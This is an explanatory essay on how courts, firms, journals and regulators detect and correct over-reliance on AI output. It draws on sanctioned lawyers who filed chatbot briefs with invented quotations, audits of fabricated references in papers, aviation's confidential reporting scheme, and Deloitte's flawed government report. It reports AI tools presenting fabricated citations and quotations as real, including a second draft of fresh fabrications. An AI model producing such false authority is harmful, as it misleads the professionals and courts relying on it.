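# How professions and organisations correct over-reliance on AI outputs

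## What over-reliance on AI is and what correcting it involves

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a wrong AI output, or acting on an output with less checking than its reliability and the stakes call for. It happens wherever people use AI text or advice in professional work, such as when a lawyer files a brief without opening the cases it cites or a doctor follows a faulty recommendation. Professions and employers respond with penalties, rules and new working habits, though sometimes they don't respond.

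A personal injury suit in Louisiana shows on a small scale how this happens. Paul Wilkins, who represented a man who said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store, filed a brief asking the federal court to keep certain evidence from the jury. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. looked up two cases that the brief cited for a single proposition and found that neither supported it. He also found that a phrase in quotation marks did not appear in the opinion cited as its source. So he checked the other citations and, in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (Edwards, 2026), listed six more false quotations, all attributed to real decisions.

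Wilkins took responsibility. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes parts of the judge's later order, which gives his explanation. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had written the brief, and a law clerk had found invented quotations in the draft. Wilkins told Claude which ones were wrong, asked it to correct them, and filed the second version without reading it. Edwards fined him $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

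### The model's error and the user's error

The false quotations were hallucinations, which are false or invented outputs of a generative model that sound plausible. Some scholars dislike the word. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, prefers "confabulation" and attributes such output to the ordinary design of language models, which predict likely words that are sometimes untrue.

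A hallucination does harm only when someone accepts it. The clerk in Wilkins's office caught the first batch, and if Wilkins had then opened the opinions and copied the real sentences, no court would have heard about it. The harm came when he accepted the second batch. The model's error and the person's failure to check it need different remedies, because a better model produces fewer false statements but doesn't make anyone check the ones that remain, and may even lead people to check less.

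People can over-rely on AI even when its output is correct. A lawyer who files ten AI-written briefs unread has over-relied ten times, even if every citation is sound. Over-reliance of this kind goes undetected, so the known cases are only those in which the output was wrong. Using an output unread is not always over-reliance, since a note to a colleague about lunch needs less checking than a court filing.

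People can also rely on machines too little. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their possible benefit. They call this rejection of a machine's capabilities "disuse", and inappropriate reliance on a machine "misuse". Correction aims to match people's reliance to what the machine can do, which sometimes means relying on it more.

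### Trust, automation bias and complacency

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on factors such as workload, the time available and people's confidence in their own skill. A lawyer can be wary of a chatbot and still file its text on the night of a deadline. In May 2026, a partner at another firm apologised to a California judge for a motion with "phantom" quotations and said he had used Claude because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

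Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They add specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the machine as a whole. Wilkins seems to have gone wrong on specificity. Claude may have been good at arranging an argument, but Wilkins asked it to quote opinions just after his own clerk had shown him that it did this badly.

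Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as Wilkins did, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. A lawyer would make a similar error by asking an AI tool to list the risky clauses in a contract and never reading the clauses missing from the list.

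Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a machine too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention links them. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. The review found that training and instructions do not prevent it.

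That last finding casts doubt on attempts to fix the problem with a warning memo or a three-hour course. It predates chatbots by more than a decade and comes from studies of automated control and decision aids, so applying it to people reading generated prose is an inference. But the conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey describe (a mostly reliable machine and a busy person with other things to do) are ordinary in a law office.

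### Why fluent text that is usually right weakens checking

When people do careless work, its form and substance tend to suffer together. A junior lawyer who garbles the page references has probably skimmed the cases too, so an experienced reader treats the sloppiness as a warning. AI-generated text removes that warning. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court documents containing AI hallucinations, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that legal citations are easy to imitate because they always follow the same format, and that the only way to test one is to look it up, since no lawyer knows every past case. Some of the false quotations in Wilkins's brief differed from the real opinion mainly in a word, such as "policy" in place of the court's "purpose" or "tortfeasor" in place of its "defendant", and a lawyer who knew the doctrine well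 would probably have accepted both.

Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that professionals are more inclined to defer to AI output when its prose is persuasive and sounds human. Her argument is legal and conceptual rather than experimental, but it fits what the older studies found about machines that seem dependable.

When an AI tool is usually right, people come to think from experience that checking its output is a waste of effort, even at an error rate where skipping the checks will eventually put a false case before a judge. Suppose that one citation in a hundred is false and that the errors are independent. (The real rate varies with the tool, and even specialised legal research products make errors.) A lawyer who checks thirty citations then has about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably start to doubt that checking is worthwhile. Yet a brief with 58 citations has about a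 44% chance of containing at least one false one. If it contains exactly one, a spot check of ten citations has only about a 17% chance of finding it.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, go further and claim that good output can come just before bad output for a mechanical reason. They model a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when a language model picks the next one. They assign a short vector to each of four kinds of content, including correct legal reasoning and fabricated authority. At each step, the model emits the kind that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. In their simulated brief, six units of correct reasoning come before the first invented case. The difficult legal question in the user's prompt causes the shift, which would mean that the tool is least dependable where there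 is little precedent and the lawyer most wants help.

The paper describes its model as an intentional simplification, and the model's timing depends on vectors that its authors assigned. The model describes how such a run could arise but gives no evidence of how often one does. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the physics, because a reader who finds the opening paragraphs sound has learned little about the later ones.

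### The steps of correction

Correction is the whole process from the discovery of one error to a lasting change in how a profession or organisation works, so a fine alone does not count as correction.

1. Finding. Someone notices the false output. In the Louisiana case a judge did, by looking up two citations.
2. Investigating. Someone establishes how the error got through. Edwards issued a show-cause order, which is a court's order that a person explain why they should not be sanctioned. Without Wilkins's answer, it would have been easy to assume that no human had reviewed any draft.
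3. Penalising. A court, regulator or employer decides who bears the blame and how heavily.
4. Writing rules. A court or professional body decides whether its existing rules cover the conduct. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Edwards's, considered a rule specific to generative AI and concluded that the rules it already had were enough.
5. Changing work. People alter who checks what, and when.
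6. Changing tools. Developers try to make software produce fewer false statements, or catch them before they leave the office. Charlotin is testing a program that looks for hallucinations in draft filings, though he cannot guarantee that it makes no mistakes itself.
7. Measuring. Someone finds out whether the errors have become rarer. Charlotin's database held about 1,600 cases in June 2026, but it is crowd-sourced, so its total depends partly on how hard people are looking.

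Real cases don't follow this logical order. Wilkins changed his procedure before Edwards fined him. Some cases also skip steps. The law clerk, for example, found the error inside the office before it harmed anyone, and the only response was a request for a new draft.

### Fixing an error and changing what produced it

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning helps in judging the results of these steps. In single-loop learning, as they describe it in *Organizational Learning* (1978), people detect an error and fix it while keeping their existing policies and goals, much as a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. In double-loop learning, people also change the policies or goals that led to the error, as if someone asked why the thermostat was set to that temperature. Argyris and Schön thought that organisations manage single-loop learning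 far more easily, partly because people at work avoid raising matters that might embarrass themselves or their superiors.

Wilkins's request to Claude was single-loop learning of the narrowest sort, because he tried to remove the flagged quotations with the same process that had produced them. After the judge's order, he changed the underlying rule. His office had worked on the unstated rule that one human review was enough, even if the text changed afterwards. He promised instead that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before anything reached the court.

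He still wanted a chatbot to write the legal argument and people to inspect it. It isn't obvious that he should have changed that goal, since an AI draft with a real final check could be as sound as a junior's draft with the same check. But the arrangement depends on people carefully inspecting, week after week, text that is nearly always fine, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that attention declines in that situation. A more thorough change would have the lawyer start from the opinions, copy the quotations from them, and use the chatbot only for the prose in between.

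The rule that needed changing may also have been the whole firm's, not just one lawyer's. Lowe's asked the court to widen its inquiry to Wilkins's entire firm, alleging an "unchecked habit" of misquotation before several courts, according to *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (Mealey's, 2026). This was an opponent's accusation during a lawsuit, and one of the lawyers asked the judge to disregard it. If the accusation were true, changing one lawyer's habits would leave most of the problem in place.

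### Why professions and firms correct differently

A profession can correct its members because it holds a few powers that an ordinary employer lacks, the most important of which is control over licences. Lawyers need a licence to practise, and the authorities that grant it can revoke it, so a serious penalty follows a lawyer from job to job. Courts have a similar but more limited power to decide who appears before them. The Straits Times reported that in a 2026 Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over briefs that cited non-existent cases, and barred two of them from her district's court for two years.

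The licence would be of little use without a shared standard of competent work that a stranger can use to judge whether someone fell short. American lawyers have such a standard in the American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt. Restrepo and colleagues describe the parts relevant to AI, which require lawyers to bring reasonable skill and thoroughness to a case, keep up with the risks of relevant technology, and supervise the people who work under them.

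Finally, somebody has to hear complaints. In October 2025 the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court separate from the federal Fifth Circuit, upheld a sanction against a lawyer over false citations generated by AI. It ordered her to take three hours of training and referred her to the state's disciplinary counsel for lawyers, who could consider her fitness to practise separately from the lawsuit in which the error arose.

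A firm has contracts and managers instead of a licensing board. Managers can act much faster than a board. They can forbid a tool or require a second reader for every report within days, and they can dismiss anyone who ignores these rules. They also see drafts that regulators never see. But they enforce only the standard the firm has promised its clients, and a member of the public harmed by a bad consulting report usually has no contract to enforce. The firm also largely decides whether anyone outside hears of the mistake. An analyst who loses a job over it can take the same habits to the next employer, with no licence at risk.

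Law firms are subject to both systems, and Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which both failed together. The firm, with roughly 440 lawyers, had once required approval from its leadership and its IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the error, it required only that the lawyer using AI review the output "meticulously". A partner with eleven years' experience, who had published on the dangers of unverified AI, put ChatGPT's text into a filing without checking the case it cited. She knew that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer reviewed it but did not consider checking the cases part of his final read. In December 2025 the court ordered the partner to pay $10,000 and the firm $50,000.

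## Finding and reporting the errors

The false citation in the Illinois case got past every partner who reviewed the filing. Once an error passes internal review, it comes to light only if someone outside the office opens the source, and usually no one is assigned to do that. Many people who find false citations are looking for something else, such as a weak point in an opponent's argument, so what they find depends on what they had a reason to read.

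### Who notices

In court, the opposing side has the strongest motive to look for AI errors. A lawyer who shows that the other side's cases don't exist weakens that side's argument and may recover the cost of doing so. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal, the respondent identified several AI-generated errors in the opening brief. The court let the appellant file a corrected version but ordered the appellant's attorneys to pay just over $8,000 in fees, as Barago reports in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026). Opposing counsel also found the 13 fake citations in *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, according to the New York State Bar Association's article *Beyond the Mirage*. This protection disappears when the other side has no lawyer, or has one who responds to the argument without looking up the cases.

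The judge or a clerk is then the last person who can keep a false case out of a ruling. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the court itself found fabrications in 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025). Judges can miss fabrications too. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom a federal court in California had appointed to handle part of a case, at first believed a brief's false citations were real. He "almost" put them into an order before noticing that he couldn't verify some of them, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025).

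Outside experts sometimes find an error by luck. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, got a Google Scholar alert that a dentistry article had cited him, but he didn't recognise the work. The title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) that he had never formally published, but the reference placed it in *Nature*. He reported the error in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and the journal corrected the dentistry article in March (Naddaf and Quill, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026). One of the article's co-authors explained that a language model had suggested the corrupted reference, which triggered the alert only because it still named Cabanac.

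Some errors can be found just by checking a reference list. A librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist, and an academic spotted false references in a report that Deloitte had sold to the Australian government. Journalists bring these errors to a wider public. The news site Retraction Watch reported the librarian's discovery in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). A few months earlier, it had reported that a World Bank paper on obesity contained at least 14 fake references.

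Inspectorates usually investigate after the harm is done, but they can examine internal records that an opponent or a journalist can't demand. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* summarises one such case. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot to draft a report with false content, and the police inspectorate for England and Wales later reviewed the evidence behind a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans.

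An automated audit needs no suspicion to start from, because a program can look up every reference in a pile of documents. The chairs of USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, turned away 21 of 1,181 submissions in their first round because of references to non-existent papers, according to Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*

Finally, the person who made the mistake can report it. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to a New York bankruptcy court to say that its staff had not followed its AI policies when they prepared an emergency motion. The letter listed the false citations in the motion and errors in earlier filings. The firm had started its review only because the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had told it about errors in the motion. Lawyers can also be grudging about correcting errors that someone else has pointed out.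 In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an employment case in Arizona, the plaintiff's attorneys filed several correction notices after the defendant pointed out fabricated citations, but the defendant complained that they still hadn't dealt with all of them. The court ordered the attorneys and their firms to pay the defendant's fees. A lawyer who is the first to spot an error in a filed brief has an awkward choice, because reporting it will be embarrassing and others might never notice it.

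### When opposing counsel miss a false citation

American judges have started to expect lawyers to check their opponents' filings for fabrications. In *Noland* the court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, but refused to award the respondents their fees because they had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the show-cause order. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), an early commentary, reads the refusal as a hint at "an evolving standard of professional competence".

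Later decisions were blunter. In November 2025 a Minneapolis court, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the non-existent cases his opponent cited. The judge wrote that lawyers have to respond to each other's arguments and that this includes a basic check of the citations, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal hearing at which Judge Hector LaSalle asked a landowner's lawyer why that side had said nothing about the errors in the plaintiff's brief.

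In March 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, criticised both sides in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration case in which the opening brief cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer who filed the brief denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from an older one. The judges directed most of their criticism at her, but added that the other side's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". They also noted that a lawyer can now submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, and have the citations checked.

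The courts criticised these opponents or withheld money from them, but punished none of them. In April 2026, a New York federal court also refused fees to a defendant in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* whose own reply had not mentioned the invented cases and who asked for sanctions only after two co-defendants had exposed them.

The harshest result came in a dispute over a pet dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos sought shared custody, and his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing it. His own lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that relied on the same cases, and the trial court adopted it. In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on them, but held that Torres had forfeited the argument because his side had written the order. The decision therefore applies to lawyers who repeat a false citation,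 and less clearly to those who only fail to spot one.

It is doubtful whether a lawyer who stays silent about an opponent's false citations has broken any rule. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts, and lawyers sign only their own filings. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, conclude that the rule probably wouldn't support sanctions against an opponent who had not cited the false cases in a signed response. They also think the Seventh Circuit's remark may not bind anyone, since the outcome didn't depend on it. Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Clients also have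 to pay for the checking, even if it finds no errors.

April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, answers that representing a client properly already means reading the cases the other side relies on. That seems right for the cases an opponent's argument depends on. It is less convincing for citations that support a routine statement of law, which lawyers used to leave unchecked. The two invented cases in *Dec* were cited this way, in the section on the standard of review, so a careful opponent might have read every case that mattered to the appeal and missed both.

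### What a spot check can find

Opening every citation in somebody else's brief takes time, so a busy lawyer or editor may settle for checking a few. How well that works depends almost entirely on how many are false. If a document has $N$ citations, of which $k$ are false, and a reader checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false citation is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

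The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to contain only sound citations.

If 14 of the 60 citations in a brief are false, a reader who checks five at random has about a 75% chance of finding a false one. The chance that all five are sound is 46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56, or about 25%. Checking eleven citations raises the chance of finding a false one to 96%.

With one false citation among 58, the formula simplifies to $n/N$. The same five checks now have about a 9% chance of finding it, and a reader would have to check 56 of the 58 to have a 95% chance. With two false citations, five checks have about a 17% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance still takes 45 checks.

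The briefs that become famous are mostly of the first kind, such as the one in *Noland*, but these are the easiest to catch, so they are a poor guide to the briefs that haven't been caught. Scientific papers are a better guide, because researchers have checked whole reference lists. Maxim Topaz, lead author of a *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, told Retraction Watch that 91% of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two. If legal briefs are at all similar, a five-citation check would miss most of those with fabricated citations.

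If a sample of citations includes a false one, that is good reason to check the entire document, but five correct citations are almost no reason to trust the rest. When even one false citation is unacceptable, as in a court filing, a person or a program has to look up every citation.

Dividing the reference list among reviewers also works much better than having each reviewer sample it. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a median of 39 references per paper at the main conferences on language processing. If one of those 39 were false and three reviewers each checked five at random, they would have about a 34% chance of finding it. They would cover the whole list if each checked a different 13.

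Sampling is more useful for judging a person's habits than for finding every error. Suppose a lawyer files 20 briefs, each with 58 citations, one of them false, and a manager checks five citations from each brief. The manager has about an 84% chance of finding at least one false citation, which is enough to start a conversation with the lawyer, but most of the 20 false citations would remain in the filed briefs.

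All these figures hold only if a check never fails. Looking up whether a case exists won't catch an invented quotation attributed to a real case, which is what Wilkins filed in Louisiana. Barago advises lawyers to open the source, find the quoted words and check whether the case supports the point, which takes far longer than a database search.

### Audits of references in scientific papers

References to nonexistent papers are among the easiest AI errors to count, because large public indexes list most real papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit so far, covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

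Their program extracted each title and searched for it in two big academic databases, matching 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references and repaired badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those.

Some of the unmatched references were real, because obscure journals and garbled titles also fail to match. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before chatbots as a control. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. For their headline figure of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, they assumed that the trend up to August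 continued to the end of the year.

Subtracting a baseline is a sensible way to handle bad matches, provided the rate of ordinary errors has not changed. However, the method estimates how many false references a collection contains without identifying them, so editors cannot use it to correct a paper. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title that several papers have cited, so a false reference passes once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of such entries is growing.

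Auditors who want to name papers have to confirm suspected false references by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences of the ACL family, the leading meetings in language processing, held in 2024 and 2025. They narrowed 741,656 references to those that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, and scored how closely each title matched the nearest one in their databases by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. A person then searched for every title that scored below 0.9 out of 1. The number of papers with at least one confirmed false reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At the most recent conference, the share was 3.7%.

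*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 0.9 threshold to 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. It found invalid citations in 1.61% of the papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. Much of that earlier period came before ChatGPT, so some of the errors such audits catch must be human. Confirming the flagged references took 16 people about a month.

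In nearly every audit, programs flag far more suspected errors than people confirm. In the table, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is an audit of computing education research. The figures from Naddaf and Quill come from *Nature*'s journalists, who checked the 100 most suspicious publications in a sample of more than 4,000.

| Audit | What the program flagged | What people confirmed | Share confirmed |
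|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 | 6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | 100 publications | 65 | 65% |

The shares differ partly because the auditors used different standards. *Nature*'s journalists looked only at the worst cases, and even there 22 of the 100 had cited real work and 13 more were unclear. Stringhini and Blackburn, who wrote a checking program for conference chairs, explain how a program can wrongly flag a real reference. It may not be able to tell where the author list ends and the title begins, the database may leave out a subtitle, and no database covers every field. An editor who acted on flags alone would mostly accuse people who had done nothing wrong. Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of a false reference. In the ACL audit,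 people confirmed a false reference in 5% of the papers with one flag and in 77% of those with four or more.

The best-known counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a top AI conference, and listed 100 hallucinated references in about 1% of them. Their page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), people at the company checked each flagged reference, and three to five reviewers had passed each paper. The list includes some real papers cited with the wrong authors, which Zhao and colleagues would not have counted because they looked only at titles. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*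 notes that GPTZero was also using the count to promote its product, which is a reason to want an independent count, although anyone can look up the entries.

At ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, GPTZero screened submissions before the chairs decided on them. It checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The chairs told *Nature* that they had rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucination but wouldn't say how many. ICLR (2026), reviewing its own process, reports that the chairs rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without review for breaking rules of any kind. If those 779 include every paper with a hallucinated reference, at most 4% of submissions had one.

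The *Lancet* audit covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Among those from 2023, one in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share was about six times as high in 2025 (one in 458), and higher again in early 2026, when seven weeks of papers gave one in 277. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 4,046 references were identified as fabricated and that the automated checker's precision was 91%, which would make roughly 360 of them genuine. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, complained that Topaz's group had given too few details of how its AI checker worked. Her complaint casts more doubt on the exact rates than on the rise, because a checker with a steady error rate would not by itself produce a tenfold increase.

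The evidence on how much existing safeguards stop seems to conflict. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. But Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells checking software to publishers, told *Nature* that his tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, so publishers must be catching many of them.

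Both could be true. Editors reject many of the worst manuscripts. One politics journal turned away a quarter of its roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. But editors seldom repair the reference list of a paper they otherwise like, and in Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

These audits count the simplest kind of false reference. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that real but inaccurate or biased citations are the bigger problem and that nobody can yet detect them well.

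### Confidential reporting in aviation

Opponents, judges and auditors never see the errors that people catch before work leaves the office, like the first batch of false quotations that Wilkins's law clerk found. Other offices could learn from such near misses which tools and tasks go wrong, but nobody has much reason to tell outsiders about a near miss.

Aviation had the same difficulty. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no way of warning other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency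 that could suspend them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) still runs.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can report what went wrong to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter about it. They then remove the names and return the date-stamped part of the form that identifies the reporter, so that NASA keeps no record of who wrote it. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities.

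The reporter gets two kinds of protection. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use an ASRS report as evidence in enforcement, again with the exception of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but under its published policy it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of qualification;
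- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can show, with the stamped slip, that the report went in within ten days.

A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake therefore does better by reporting it quickly, even if nobody else noticed.

NASA puts the anonymous reports in a public database and prints a selection, largely in the reporters' own words, in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*. When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the people who can fix it. The reports don't show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them. The number of reports about a problem may jump only because pilots have begun to worry about it.

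No profession appears to have an equivalent for AI errors. American medicine comes closest. A 2005 federal law lets doctors and hospitals report mistakes to patient safety organisations and largely keeps those reports out of lawsuits. The reports could include bad AI recommendations, but the scheme wasn't designed for AI and doesn't waive penalties as the FAA does. Clinicians can also report only the errors they notice. Public collections of AI incidents serve a different purpose. The OECD entry on West Midlands Police, for example, is a machine-written summary of news coverage, so it would not include an error that never made the news.

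Lawyers would find it hard to apply the aviation model to false citations already filed in court. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer who has made a false statement of law to a court to correct it, and a confidential report to someone else would not satisfy that duty. The model would be easier to apply to near misses, because no court has been misled. A lawyer could describe a fabricated case that a clerk caught in a draft, leaving out the client's details, and other firms would learn what the tool had done.

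Lawyers' willingness to report errors would depend on who received the reports. A state bar would have the same problem the FAA once had, because it can act against the licence of anyone who admits an error to it. Malpractice insurers cannot do that, but they set premiums, so lawyers would be wary of reporting to them too. A university law library would have neither power, but the courts or the bar would still need to promise lawyers something in return for reporting, as the FAA did.

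## Working out what happened and who is responsible

An organisation that learns of a false statement in its work often has to explain it before anyone has investigated properly. A consulting firm, a police force and a law firm all did this in 2025 and early 2026, and each gave a first account that turned out to be wrong or incomplete. A proper investigation has to establish:

- which tool produced the false text, and what material the user gave it;
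- at what stage of the work this happened;
- who checked the output, and whether they opened the sources or only read the prose;
- who signed or approved the work, and what they relied on;
- what the organisation had told all these people about AI, in training and in its written policy on that date.

What happened and who is responsible determine what is worth changing. If a tool garbled references during final formatting, carefully checking the reference list may be enough. If staff used the tool to find evidence, someone has to re-examine the conclusions too.

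### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to check whether the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers complied with the law and the department's own policy. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that seemed to be outside her field. He recalled knowing at once that the book was either a hallucination "or the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it (Associated Press, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, published by Castanet).

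On 22 August a journalist asked the department about four doubtful references. That afternoon the department's deputy secretary emailed the questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*).

Deloitte's fullest explanation came on 2 September, in a letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. Deloitte (2025) described three uses of generative AI:

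1. With the employment department's consent, the team used a set of ChatGPT-based tools, running on the department's own cloud account, to analyse the welfare system's code.
2. Shortly before delivering the report, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, to shorten an existing summary of a court case.
3. It also used ChatGPT and MyAssist to "complete and format" citations, giving them the source list, the draft citations and a style guide.

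Deloitte told Finance that everyone on the team had received AI training, which covered the need to check all outputs against the sources. The firm wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

If AI only damaged the references at the end, the analysis could still be sound. The four references the journalist queried partly support this account. One had the right author, journal, year and issue for a real article by Terry Carney but the wrong title, which a formatting tool could plausibly have caused. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the two non-existent books. But bad formatting can't explain another of the journalist's complaints, that Deloitte had cited Carney's article in support of principles for modular design when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

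Rudge found another reason for doubt in the corrected report. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* says he told The Guardian that Deloitte had replaced single fake references with five or more real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If a tool had only garbled a reference, the obvious correction would be to restore the original. His argument is strong but not conclusive, since an embarrassed firm might add extra sources to be safe.

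The most serious error was an invented quotation, attributed to a federal judge, in the summary of the court case. The case had challenged the government's unlawful automated welfare debts, and Deloitte's report was meant to assess whether another automated welfare system followed the law.

Deloitte delivered the corrected report on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer. It had fixed the citations, rewritten the case summary and edited the prose, but maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Jacobs reports in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the reference list shrank from 141 works to 127.

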